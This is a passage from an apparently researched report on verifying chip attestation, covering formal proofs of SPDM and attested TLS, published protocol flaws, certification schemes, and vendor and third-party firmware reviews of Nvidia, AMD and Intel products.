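Tamarin, a widely used proof tool, starts from a violation of the property and searches backwards for a way it could have happened. Suppose a verifier accepted a report that D never signed. Under rule 3, the report must have a signature from D's key. Only rule 2 or someone with the key could have produced that signature. Rule 2 is excluded because D never signed the report, and no rule reveals the key. The search therefore ends in a contradiction, which proves the property for any number of chips, verifiers and sessions.

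If rule 3 left out the nonce comparison, as Project Veraison's TPM modules did, Tamarin would find a counterexample in which D answers nonce 58, the attacker saves the report, and the verifier later accepts it in reply to nonce 91, which D never signed. If a fourth rule let the attacker obtain D's key, the property would fail at once, so researchers usually add an exception such as "unless D's key has leaked".

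Real protocols need many more rules, and the search may run out of memory or never finish. Researchers then have to guide it by proving intermediate facts, called lemmas.

### Separate proofs for the parts of SPDM

Nvidia's driver and GPU communicate through SPDM, so a flaw in that standard could affect GPU attestation. In *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023) built the first formal models of the standard, covering version 1.2.1. Until then, the only public security analysis was a three-page section on threats in a white paper. The researchers took six to seven person-months, partly because they had to work out the permitted message sequences from almost 200 pages of prose.

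The analysis uses four models because Tamarin could not handle the whole protocol at once. One covers attestation. Each of the other three covers one way for a host and a device to set up an encrypted session: using certificates, public keys installed at manufacture, or a secret key installed in both at manufacture.

Tamarin proved a property of attestation similar to the one above: if a host accepts signed measurements under an honest device's key, that device sent them. The proof took six seconds once the researchers had supplied four lemmas. They left out unsigned measurements, which SPDM also allows, because these cannot authenticate anything. Tamarin also proved that an attacker cannot learn a session's secret when the host is communicating with an honest device.

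SPDM authenticates keys, not the devices that hold them, so the proof does not rule out relays. In a relay, a genuine chip signs the customer's nonce, so the proven property holds even though the chip is in another machine. Cremers and colleagues recommended including device identifiers in the record of messages that SPDM devices sign. That would help only if the verifier already knew which identifier to expect.

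They also warned about manufacturer-defined messages, which SPDM hardly restricts. A badly designed one could reuse the protocol's secrets and undo the guarantees.

All three researchers worked at CISPA, a publicly funded research centre in Germany. The 2023 paper's acknowledgements list no sponsor. People at Intel involved with SPDM answered questions about the standard.

### The flaw between two modes

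The separate models could not capture attacks that mix messages from different modes. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, therefore combined the models into one with 71 rules, more than the 63 in a well-known Tamarin model of TLS 1.3. Using Tamarin, they found an attack on the mode that uses a shared secret key, although they had expected the combination to be secure but hard to prove secure.

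In shared-key mode, each side proves its identity by showing that it has the shared secret. In certificate mode, the device always proves its identity, but the host does so only if the device requests it. An attacker could start a session in certificate mode without proving their identity, then finish it as though it had been in shared-key mode. The device did not track the mode. It checked the final message with keys from the certificate exchange, which the attacker also had, and accepted the match as proof that the attacker knew the shared secret.

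The attacker needed access to the communication channel and a device that supported both modes, but no stolen key or special hardware. The researchers demonstrated the attack in a software emulator running libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation. Every version they examined, from December 2021 to January 2023, was vulnerable, and so was an implementation written in Rust. DMTF registered the flaw as CVE-2023-31127, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

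The attack let an impostor pose as a trusted host, which is different from forging a device's measurements. It could still matter for attestation, because SPDM lets hosts install some certificates on a device remotely. A device that accepts certificates from any host it has authenticated might accept one from an attacker.

Cremers and colleagues proposed that the device remember how a session began and reject a final message from the wrong mode. DMTF released a patch for libspdm about two months after their report and added the check to version 1.3 of the standard.

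The researchers then added the check to their model and proved four properties of the corrected protocol:

- A host can authenticate a device.
- Signed measurements arrive unaltered.
- The two sides can authenticate each other in all three modes.
- An attacker cannot learn the secret behind a session's keys.

Tamarin completed the main proofs in under three hours, but it had needed human guidance to find the flaw. In automatic mode, it had not found the flaw after four hours. A search that finds no attack is therefore weak evidence of security unless it ends in a proof.

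Finding the attack also depended on the choice of model. Researchers often model each participant as a fixed sequence of steps, which is natural in some other tools. That would have hidden the attack, because the model would have allowed the final message only after the correct opening. Cremers and colleagues therefore suggest re-examining earlier proofs of other large protocols.

The corrected model does not cover every risk. SPDM's developers told the researchers that devices with little memory might reuse certificates from one connection in another. This could allow a similar confusion between certificates and pre-installed public keys, and the patch does not distinguish between the two modes. The researchers recommend storing the exact mode.

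### Post-quantum SPDM

A large enough quantum computer could break the signatures and key exchanges that most devices use today. PQShield, which sells post-quantum cryptography, reports in *Post-quantum security in platform management* that SPDM 1.4, which DMTF published in May 2025, is the first version to support algorithms meant to resist such a computer.

The existing proofs do not automatically cover the new version. SPDM 1.2 uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side contributes a secret number and the order does not matter. If the secrets are 2 and 3 and the public base is 5, one side calculates (5²)³, the other calculates (5³)², and both get 15,625. With ML-KEM, the new key-exchange method, the two roles are not interchangeable, because one side produces a secret and sends it in a form that only the other can unlock.

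*Potential Risks of Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3* (Sardar, 2026) argues that this change invalidates existing TLS proofs made with ProVerif, a protocol verifier like Tamarin. Researchers have to prove the new exchange secure separately, though an invalid proof does not mean that anyone has found an attack. The same probably applies to SPDM. An earlier proposal for post-quantum SPDM left security analysis to future work. Another claimed proofs, but Cremers and colleagues could not obtain them. None of the works discussed here proves SPDM 1.4 secure.

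Proofs about signed measurements are probably easier to carry over than proofs about encrypted sessions. These models treat every signature scheme as unbreakable, so replacing one scheme with another changes little in the proof.

### Intel TDX and Arm CCA

A customer who uses a GPU in confidential mode also relies on the host processor's attestation. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2024) used ProVerif to analyse Intel's TDX and Arm's counterpart, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The models are based on both companies' specifications and on extensive discussions with them, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms.

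In their models, TDX did not guarantee the integrity, freshness and secrecy being tested if the customer trusted only the components on Intel's list. The failure appeared only when the models included the initialisation that takes place before a verifier requests a report.

Two of the four authors worked at Arm, so they had an interest in how the two designs compared. The team published its models, so other researchers can check the result.

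*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) is a similar review of AMD's equivalent. It reports both positive and negative results from a Tamarin model and suggests countermeasures.

### Attestation inside encrypted connections

A cloud customer usually receives a report over TLS and needs to know that the report and the connection belong to the same server. Some designs send the report during the handshake in place of the usual certificate that names the server. Supporters of one such design brought it to the IETF as a draft standard. In *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) found that the draft's eighth version broke TLS's authentication of the server.

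An attacker could divert the customer to a different server that also has a valid report. Usama and Peg (2026; Usama is Sardar's middle name) say this is possible because no certificate names the server and the measurements do not include its internet name. The customer could unknowingly connect to a server in another data centre, perhaps one with poor physical security.

Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, compared a design that creates the report before the handshake with one that creates it during the handshake. He also tested five possible repairs to the second design. This table includes the repair that met the most goals:

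| Property | Report created before the handshake | Report created during the handshake | Strongest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the report | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The report is fresh | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The customer has reached the intended server | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The report is bound to the secret that the two ends exchanged | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The report is bound to the keys that encrypt the customer's data | Fails | Fails | Fails |

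The last property fails because those keys do not exist yet when the server creates the report, so Sardar favours attestation after the handshake. He considered neither original design suitable for standardisation.

The weak binding matters most if a key leaks. In both designs, the report authenticates a temporary key that the server creates. In Sardar's model, an attacker can obtain that key and could then present the server's report on their own connection. This would be harder without the key, so the danger depends on how well the server protects it.

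The problem also affected working software. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* reports that Sardar and two colleagues, from IBM and the University of Namur, presented their findings to an IETF working group in January 2026. They found relay attacks on all current implementations that attest during the handshake, including Cocos AI's own platform, Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697.

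Anjuna says the research broke one way of combining attestation with TLS, not the hardware or attestation itself. It was responding to what it describes as some headlines claiming that the research had broken confidential computing's core trust mechanism. Sardar's results support Anjuna's distinction, since no attacker in his model could alter a report unless the attestation key leaked or the hash function was weak.

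Other designs keep the server's certificate and add a separate link to the report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which attests that the server's contribution to the current key exchange came from inside the protected environment. *PRA-TLS* applies attestation to the client's software. Its developers verified security properties of the design in Tamarin and published their model, so others can check whether the model's rules match the design.

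### Verified firmware

A proof about a protocol does not cover the code that implements it. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes a joint project to implement part of SPDM 1.1 in firmware. The developers used RecordFlux, which generates code from a precise description of a protocol's messages, and SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical proof. Developers can use SPARK to prove, for example, that a program never reads past the end of a message, an error that attackers commonly exploit to take over firmware. AdaCore makes both tools, and this is its own account of the project.

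Verified code can still implement a flawed protocol. The flaw that let an attacker switch modes was already in SPDM 1.1, so a program that supported both modes and followed that version exactly would have been vulnerable.

A complete proof has to connect the two levels. The 2023 programme for SPLASH, a programming-research conference, lists work by Arm and Amazon engineers on a method for verifying Arm's CCA from its specification to its implementations.

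To cover a device's identity, the proof would also need to include the start-up code that measures the next stage and derives the attestation key. One early design for simple embedded devices left the key exposed because it assumed that a processor could instantly switch off interruptions from other software. There was a short delay, during which malicious software could take the key. Researchers have since verified a complete attestation design for such devices, but a data-centre GPU has several security processors and far more firmware. None of the works discussed here includes a proof of a GPU's identity code.

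### Where the proofs stop

Most of Sardar's guarantees for attestation inside TLS depend on the attestation key not having leaked. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues obtained such a key and forged reports with it, which a better protocol would not have detected.

The models assume that nobody can forge a signature or find two texts with the same hash. When Cremers and colleagues tested the models with broken signatures and hashes, the guarantee for measurements failed. They left for later work a detailed study of downgrade attacks, in which an attacker tricks two devices into choosing an old, weak algorithm that both still support.

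**Measurements.** Sardar assumes that a device describes its own state correctly and that the state does not change after it is measured. In the BadRAM attack, an AMD processor signed a false report about an altered virtual machine. The earlier property, Sign(D, n, m), was still true because the processor did sign that measurement, even though the measurement was wrong.

These models record the order of events, but not the time between them or where they happened. A GPU would still satisfy the property if its owner secretly moved it from Gdańsk to Kaliningrad.

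None of the works discussed here models Nvidia's whole process, from the GPU's report to the decision to mark the GPU as ready. The SPDM proofs cover the exchange of signed measurements but leave out Nvidia's reference values, its revocation service and the link to a confidential virtual machine. Without a full specification from Nvidia, outside researchers would have to infer some of the rules.

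The most useful property to test would concern the processor and the GPU together. If customer C accepts reports from virtual machine M and GPU G, then M should have an encrypted session with G:

Accept(C, M, G) ⇒ Session(M, G)

The TEE.fail attack that uses a borrowed GPU report violates this property, but it also needed a stolen Intel key. A formal model could show whether an attacker can violate the property without such a key.

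## Standards bodies, certification and independent laboratories

People use "verification" to mean writing a specification, testing whether a product conforms to it, or attacking the product. A chip can pass a conformity test and still be vulnerable to attack. For example, a laboratory testing against SPDM 1.2 could have passed a device with the flaw that Cremers and colleagues found, because the flaw was in the standard itself.

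The specification for chip 0417, from the toy exchange, defines how to calculate a signature. To test conformity, a laboratory gives the chip the hash 14 and checks that it returns 20. An attacker could measure the current the chip draws while signing and try to work out its private key, 7. A chip that leaks its key this way still returns 20 every time, so it passes the conformity test.

### The standards behind a GPU's report

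DMTF, an industry association, publishes SPDM and its reference implementation, along with software that manufacturers can use to test their own devices. These tests can show that a device's responses have the right form and order, but not that the measurement it returns matches the firmware it is running.

The Trusted Computing Group, the association behind the TPM, publishes a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) for deriving a device's identity from a secret and its firmware. Suppose a chip has the fused secret 9, and its first code measures the next program and gets 22. The toy hash from before adds the two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 31. The chip then blocks access to the 9 until the next restart and passes the 31 to the program, which derives its keys from it. If someone alters the program so that its measurement is 27, the result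 is 3, and the program derives different keys that do not match the manufacturer's certificate.

The H100 derives its attestation key on a similar principle. The method works only if later code cannot access the secret, and that depends on the particular chip's circuits. Shen and Qin's extraction of AMD's root seed shows how this protection can fail.

The IETF defines the roles of attester, verifier and relying party used earlier, along with formats for the data they exchange. Nvidia combines these with DMTF's standards. According to its attestation guide for network devices, Nvidia stores the certificate chain in the first of SPDM's numbered certificate slots and shares reference values as CoRIM files, a format developed at the IETF. Common formats reduce the amount of new software a verifier needs for each manufacturer. But the IETF does not test products, and its standards did not prevent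 the missing nonce check in Project Veraison.

PCI-SIG, the association that maintains PCI Express, publishes TDISP, the standard used for Blackwell's direct encrypted connection. It also runs compliance tests for PCI Express products, mainly so that products from different companies work together.

### What a NIST certificate covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart run a programme that validates cryptographic modules. A module is the part of a product that does the cryptography, and the manufacturer chooses its boundary. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and NIST reviews their reports before issuing a certificate. US federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive data with cryptography.

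Algorithm testing is like checking that 14 becomes 20, but with many more inputs. Module testing, under the FIPS 140-3 standard, also covers how the product stores and erases keys, who may use them, whether it checks its own firmware, and how well its casing protects it. A relay would not make a module fail this testing, because a relayed report comes from a chip whose cryptography works correctly.

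The H100 has such a certificate. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the validation, lists it as number 5446, at security level 2 on a scale of 1 to 4. At Level 2, physical tampering must leave visible signs, but the module does not have to erase its keys when someone opens it. Visible signs help a cloud company that inspects its own servers, but not an exporter when the only person who sees the chip is the one it suspects.

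A certificate may not cover power measurement and similar techniques. A record on sec-certs, a website that collects certification data, shows that an Amazon Nitro chip's certificate marks both "non-invasive security" and "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. "Non-invasive security" covers attacks through power use and electromagnetic emissions. A buyer would have to read the security policy that accompanies the H100's certificate to find out what Nvidia claimed for the chip and which part of the GPU counts as the module.

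A certificate applies to particular hardware and firmware versions. In a monthly list of new certificates, for example, NIST (2025) lists one company's security module as hardware version 0x81001BD9 with firmware version 1.0.1. A manufacturer that changes the module's firmware must submit the new version before claiming validation for it. NIST also warns in the list that the certification mark does not imply endorsement of the product by NIST or either government.

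FIPS 140 validation is slow. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* dates the H100's entry on the list of modules under laboratory test to 22 February 2024. The same snapshot includes a module added on 17 July 2025, so the GPU was still on the list almost 17 months later. *Cryptographic Testing*, the test laboratory atsec's record of its own work, dates certificate 5445 to 28 July 2026 and certificate 5461 to 5 August. The H100's certificate number falls between these two. If NIST numbers its certificates in order, it issued the H100's between those dates, about 29 months after the GPU appeared on the list. By then, Nvidia had announced two newer generations.

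### Certificates for other Nvidia and AMD products

Nvidia has also submitted the PSC module from Vera, the host processor of its Vera Rubin generation. An Nvidia glossary defines the PSC as the Platform Security Controller, an embedded security engine. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows the module in NIST's queue from 21 August 2026 until at least 6 November, when it had been under review for 51 days.

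The module was no longer listed in NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 26 November. NIST may have certified it, but it could also be one of the eight hidden entries among the list's 181, or it could have left the queue without a certificate.

AMD's entries are for other kinds of product. The laboratory atsec reports certificate 4723 for a cryptographic coprocessor in AMD's security processor. The certified version, codenamed Phoenix, belongs to a family of laptop chips. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows two more versions, "Granite Ridge" and "Phoenix2", in the queue in early September. Those names are also codenames for personal-computer chips. Neither version was among the entries displayed in late November.

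A company can also advertise that a laboratory is testing its product. NIST's *IUT List* of 28 November contains 226 modules under test, one of them hidden. The displayed entries include AMD's Versal ACAP, a programmable chip, but no Nvidia products. NIST describes the list as a marketing service for vendors and has no detailed information about the modules on it, so an entry is not evidence that a product is secure.

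Neither of the November lists includes a module named after the AI accelerators AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium or Intel Gaudi. This is weak evidence about those chips, because a module's name doesn't always show which product contains it and the lists leave out modules that already have certificates.

Nvidia also holds a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme that includes attack testing. The manufacturer first writes a "security target", which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the protections it claims. A laboratory examines the design and documents, repeats some of the manufacturer's tests, and then tries to break in. A national authority reviews the work and issues the certificate. For the break-in stage, laboratories that test smartcards for certification use the attack-potential scores described earlier.

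However, the certificate is for software. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records a Dutch certificate for part of Nvidia's operating system for cars. Its evaluation level is EAL4+, on a scale of thoroughness from 1 to 7. The laboratory assumed an attacker with "enhanced-basic" abilities, one step above the lowest band. None of this applies to the H100, which has different firmware and faces different attackers.

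| Product | Certificate or status | Date | Type of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | FIPS 140-3 Level 2, no. 5446 | Late July or early August 2026 | Data-centre GPU |
| Nvidia Vera PSC | In NIST's queue; outcome unclear | 21 August to at least 6 November 2026 | Security controller |
| Nvidia DRIVE OS virtualization software 6.0.9.3.1 | Common Criteria EAL4+ | February 2026 | Software for cars |
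| AMD security coprocessor, "Phoenix" | FIPS 140-3, no. 4723 | Submitted September 2023 | Part of a laptop chip |
| AMD security coprocessors, "Granite Ridge" and "Phoenix2" | In NIST's queue; outcome unclear | September 2026 | Parts of personal-computer chips |
| AMD Versal ACAP | At a test laboratory | Since August 2025 | Programmable chip |

An exporter could ask for a Common Criteria evaluation in which the security target treats the chip's owner as the attacker and the laboratory tries to extract the identity key. A manufacturer that excluded physical attacks from its security target could get a certificate without anyone trying to extract the key.

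### The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. reviews

Both schemes rely heavily on documents and fixed requirements, whereas many of the flaws described earlier were mistakes in firmware. In October 2023, the Open Compute Project, a non-profit through which large data-centre companies share hardware designs, started a programme for reviewing such firmware, called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). In its launch announcement, the project expected S.A.F.E. to reduce the cost of repeated audits of the same devices. The project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* includes GPUs among the data-centre devices it describes.

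Only approved firms may carry out the reviews. Atredis Partners, one of the first three approved, says it helped develop the method and describes the device makers as its partners. Such ties are not unusual in security testing, and people who have reviewed firmware are well placed to write a method for it. But the ties give the reviewer a commercial reason to keep the manufacturer satisfied.

A review starts with a threat model, which determines what the reviewer concentrates on. If the manufacturer already has one, the reviewer checks whether it is complete and matches the current design, according to NCC Group, which conducts such reviews. Keysight's *Server Component Security for OCP SAFE* identifies 20 assessment areas, including secure boot, firmware updates, debugging, cryptography and attestation.

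Reviewers can see material that outside researchers rarely get. For products that need to resist physical attack, IOActive (2026) recommends reading the circuit design as well as measuring side channels and injecting faults. It says the root of trust, the security processor and long-term secrets may need this. This work could show whether a voltage glitch exposes a GPU's identity key. But it belongs to a separate scope of review, and a S.A.F.E. report on a device does not by itself mean that anyone did this work.

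The manufacturer receives a confidential full report, and the Open Compute Project publishes a short report, signed by the reviewer, through its online marketplace. The short report lists the reviewed firmware's version and hash, so a customer can tell whether the review covers a given release. A customer could also compare that hash with a chip's measurement, if the manufacturer explains how the two correspond. Nvidia's attestation reports, for example, contain 64 records, which outsiders could not easily match to one firmware file without an explanation.

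Microsoft, whose employee Bryan Kelly helps lead the programme, says the signature attests to the quality of the component, while NCC Group claims only that a reviewer followed a common, standardised approach. NCC Group's narrower claim fits the programme's original design better, because S.A.F.E. did not set security requirements for devices. The Open Compute Project added these in January 2026 under the name S.O.L.I.D., according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. An earlier review could have followed the method correctly even if the device had weak protections.

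New firmware needs a new assessment. NCC Group describes follow-up reviews that cover only the changes, which should take less time than starting again. Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) dates version 1.1 of the framework to October 2024. That version added support for manifests, which list the files in a release.

### What an open root of trust lets outsiders check

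With closed firmware, the public has to trust the reviewer's summary. Caliptra is meant to avoid this for the most sensitive part of a chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as an open design for a small root of trust that a company can build into a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. The published material includes the circuit design, the read-only start-up code and the firmware. Caliptra measures the first firmware the larger chip loads, derives keys by the DICE method, and signs attestation reports.

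Outsiders can read the code that handles the device secret, simulate the circuits, and look for single comparisons like the one Buhren and Krachenfels skipped with a voltage glitch. They can also compile the firmware themselves and compare its hash with the measurement a chip reports. None of this is possible for the H100, and public sources disagree even on which of its internal processors signs the report.

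Publishing Caliptra's design does not prove that the chip in a server matches it. The manufacturer still connects Caliptra to the rest of the chip, programs the fuses, and keeps or destroys any copies of the secrets. The physical layout, which affects how much information a chip leaks through its power use, also differs between products. A company can also support the project without using Caliptra in a particular GPU. Nvidia's H100, for example, has the company's own Foundation Security Processor.

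### One GPU from design to sale

Suppose a manufacturer designs a GPU called G1 and wants to sell it to cloud providers that serve hospitals and to buyers who need an export licence.

1. The designers follow SPDM, DICE and TDISP. At this point they have a design that should work with other companies' products, but no outside evidence about it.
2. They run DMTF's test software and take the card to PCI-SIG's compliance tests. G1 passes both.
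3. An accredited laboratory tests the cryptography in G1's security processor with firmware 4.0. Two years later, NIST issues a Level 2 certificate.
4. Meanwhile, a S.A.F.E. reviewer reads the source code of firmware 4.0 and finds two serious flaws. The manufacturer fixes them in version 4.1, and the reviewer publishes a short report on that version.
5. The manufacturer adds a feature and ships G1 with version 4.2.

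A customer who asks for an attestation report learns that the chip is a genuine G1 running version 4.2, which matches the manufacturer's reference values. But NIST's certificate is for 4.0 and the S.A.F.E. report is for 4.1. The customer could insist on 4.0 because NIST certified it, but that version has the two flaws. Version 4.2 is probably the better choice, after a review of the changes.

| Claim about a G1 running version 4.2 | Outside evidence |
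|---|---|
| Its signatures are correct | NIST certificate, for version 4.0 |
| Reviewers found no unfixed serious flaws in its firmware | S.A.F.E. report, for version 4.1 |
| Its identity key resists power measurement, glitches and lasers | None, because nobody attempted these attacks |
| It is connected to the customer's virtual machine | None from the certificates; the virtual machine has to check this itself |
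| It is in the country on the export licence | None |

The manufacturer could fill the third row by paying for a physical attack review. Filling the fourth row requires a check each time the customer starts work, because a laboratory cannot know which machine somebody will later connect.

### Testing a claim about location

None of the certificates in either table covers a chip's location. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for attestation evidence, does include an optional field for latitude, longitude and accuracy. If a device fills that field from a GPS receiver, false signals could still make the reported location wrong.

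A useful test would examine the whole location check, including the landmark servers, rather than the chip alone. A laboratory could put GPUs at known sites on both sides of a border and have a team try to disguise their locations with leased fibre, added delays and forwarding servers. It could count how often the check accepts a GPU on the wrong side and how often it flags one on the right side.

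The laboratory would also need a limit for each kind of error, because without limits no system could fail. The clause of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes sets neither limit. If Congress passes the bill in that form, the Commerce Department would have to set the limits before any laboratory could certify a product against them.

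## Manufacturers' security teams and outside reviews of closed firmware

Most of the firmware that protects an H100's identity key is secret, so the people best placed to find its flaws work for Nvidia. Outsiders can look for flaws only by reading source code that a manufacturer shares with them or by studying the finished product.

### How manufacturers test their own products

Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, describes how Intel tests TDX. Engineers review the threat model before they finalise the design, then analyse the hardware, firmware and software during development. Valamehr's team, INT31, attacks the product as an outsider would and holds hackathons to find attacks that combine weaknesses in several layers. Kodalapura, also of INT31, writes that the team helped define a set of threats to the whole platform. These are Intel's accounts of its own work.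 Valamehr does not say how many flaws the internal teams found, so outsiders cannot judge how well the process works.

Nvidia's staff also attack their own firmware. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2021, Adam Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov presented an exercise against Nvidia firmware written in SPARK, the programming language designed for mathematical proof. According to Moy, in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link*, they ended up attacking RISC-V instead. RISC-V is an open processor specification that the small security processors inside an H100 follow. RISC-V International says Nvidia's team found an ambiguity in the definition of one register, which holds the address of the code a processor runs after an error. Someone with physical access might exploit the ambiguity by deliberately causing an error, for example with a voltage glitch.

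Proofs about the firmware would not have ruled this out, because they assume that the processor carries out every instruction correctly. AdaCore's *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* says Nvidia used SPARK to prove that its root-of-trust code conforms to its specifications. Bristol, AdaCore's marketing manager, describes the verified code more narrowly, as selected firmware components close to the GPU. Both descriptions come from AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. A customer would still need to know whether the H100's attestation code is among those components.

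### Nvidia's security bulletins

NVIDIA asks people who find a flaw to report it privately so that it can prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public. It publishes security bulletins and thanks the finders by name. Its 2026 list includes two people at Oasis Security and Matrosov, who presented the 2021 exercise and is now credited with finding four flaws.

The examples in this table come from public notices by the UAE Cyber Security Council, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE (*CVE-2025-23301*, 2025; *CVE-2026-47626*, 2026) and the security firm Cybersecurity Help (*Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks*, 2026). HGX boards and DGX systems contain Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while DGX Spark is a small desktop computer.

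| Flaw | Product | What an attacker might do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0114 | Management controller on Hopper HGX boards | Take over the controller from the server's management processor | 8.1 |
| CVE-2024-0141 | GPU VBIOS | Write to an "unsupported registry" while renting the GPU | 6.8 |
| CVE-2025-23301 | HGX and DGX | Set an unsafe level of debug access | 4.2 |
| CVE-2025-33187 | DGX Spark | Reach protected areas of the chip, with privileged access | Critical |
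| CVE-2025-33242 | B300 microcontroller firmware | Disrupt service through a flaw in debug protections | Low |
| CVE-2026-47626 | DGX Spark | Run their own code, with privileged access | 8.2 |

CVE-2025-23301 is the most relevant to attestation because it involves debug access, which engineers use to see and change what a chip is doing. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23301* lists Blackwell systems with VBIOS versions up to 1.2.0 among those affected. The description, which comes from Nvidia's own security team, mentions only denial of service as a possible result. It is hard to judge without the firmware whether the same access could expose anything more sensitive.

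A fix protects a cloud customer only if the verifier requires it. A GPU with an old VBIOS will accurately report the old measurement, which may still match the reference values Nvidia published for that version. The verifier therefore needs to enforce a minimum version as well as check measurements against a list of correct values.

### Google's reviews of AMD and Intel

Google has reviewed AMD's and Intel's code with both companies' cooperation. It sells confidential virtual machines that run on their processors, so it wants to find flaws before they harm its customers. It also benefits if the reviews reassure those customers.

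Forshaw (2022) describes a review of the security processor in AMD's third-generation EPYC chips, which controls how the chip starts and acts as its root of trust. AMD gave the reviewers source code and production chips to try hardware attacks on. They found 19 issues, from misused cryptography to errors that corrupted the firmware's memory, and AMD fixed them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* describes the review as part of a five-year collaboration.

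Shen and Qin still extracted the root seed from the same generation of processor in 2026. The source-code review had improved the firmware but left at least one way to get the key.

Google's first review of TDX took place before Intel released the product. The review lasted nine months and identified 81 possible lines of attack, according to SoS-VO's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*. Google Project Zero (2023) reports ten confirmed vulnerabilities, all of which Intel fixed before the final release. Nine fixes were in TDX's code and one was in written guidance. The reviewers also identified five areas where later versions could have extra protection. Intel then published the source code.

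The next version, TDX 1.5, added 34,862 lines of code to the module that protects virtual machines. Much of the new code supports live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues reviewed this version for Google in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (2026). They read the code and used Google's Gemini model to help analyse it. They also ran standard code-analysis programs, which found little, and wrote tools to test possible attacks on a real TDX machine. The first team had not had access to one.

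In five months, the team found five vulnerabilities and another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Four of the vulnerabilities could leak the TDX module's confidential memory, and the fifth let a malicious host take over a virtual machine completely. CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities In Xeon's TDX Security Feature* quotes the researchers as saying that the host could change a setting from "migratable" to "debug" during a migration, then read everything in the virtual machine.

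The host could do this after the virtual machine had passed attestation. A customer might check a report that was accurate when the processor signed it, find nothing wrong and send the data, which the operator could then read by using the flaw.

Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Swidowski and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used them against Google's customers. Each TDX component has a security version number that appears in the attestation report, so customers can refuse a machine without the fixes.

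The vulnerabilities were in the version Intel was already shipping, and Valamehr notes that that version's source code was public at the time. Microsoft and Intel had also reviewed version 1.5 and found other vulnerabilities. So neither publishing the code nor one expert review had uncovered a flaw that defeated the product's main purpose.

Google's review also had gaps. Intel did not provide the source code for MCHECK, a program that checks the processor's configuration, which Swidowski and colleagues describe as "undocumented, closed source, and complex". They did not review the program that signs attestation reports or the one that manages migrations, which was not ready. They also left out side-channel attacks that trace a virtual machine's memory use.

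### Studying closed systems from outside

Gu and colleagues had no source code for the H100's firmware, so they looked at what the GPU exposes to the host, the computer it is connected to. Software on the host controls the GPU through registers, which are small storage locations with particular functions. In confidential mode, the GPU is supposed to hide most registers from the host. The researchers tried to read all 4,194,304 possible register locations, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode.

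In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the locations returned a value other than zero. In confidential mode, only 0.22% did, or 1,042 locations. This is good evidence that the GPU blocks most access, but it does not show that the remaining registers are harmless. Nvidia has not published what most of them do, though an engineer with the internal documentation could look them up. Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to explain why these registers need to remain visible.

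The researchers also watched messages between the driver and the GPU. The commands were encrypted, but information about the queue that held them was not. A malicious host could see when the driver sent a command and might be able to repeat commands, skip them or change their order. The time a transfer took could also reveal whether it was small or large. These weaknesses do not let anyone forge an attestation report, but they affect the protection a customer expects after accepting one. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

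They could not assess the protection of CUDA, the Nvidia software that carries customers' data and programs to the GPU, because important parts of it are closed. Their results for CUDA's secrecy and integrity are both question marks.

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS describes its tests of an early Google Cloud service that combined Intel processors with H100s. CENSUS tried to calculate the correct measurements instead of accepting the suppliers' values. It succeeded for parts of the virtual machine's software. But Google had not published the source code of the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and CENSUS found no official way to compile Intel's TDX module and get the measurement that the processor reports.

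Customers can use published source code to check what is running only if they can build an identical program from it. The field meant to identify who signed the TDX module was empty. Intel told CENSUS that this was normal when Intel was the signer.

| Review | Access | Main result | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's security processor, 2022 | Source code and production chips | 19 issues | AMD fixed them |
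| Intel TDX 1.0, 2023 | Source code before release | 10 vulnerabilities | Intel fixed them before release |
| Intel TDX 1.5, 2026 | Source code and a test machine | 5 vulnerabilities and 35 lesser findings | Intel fixed the vulnerabilities |
| Nvidia H100, Gu and colleagues | Finished GPU and open parts of the driver | Exposed registers and message details; CUDA unresolved | Researchers reported them to Nvidia |
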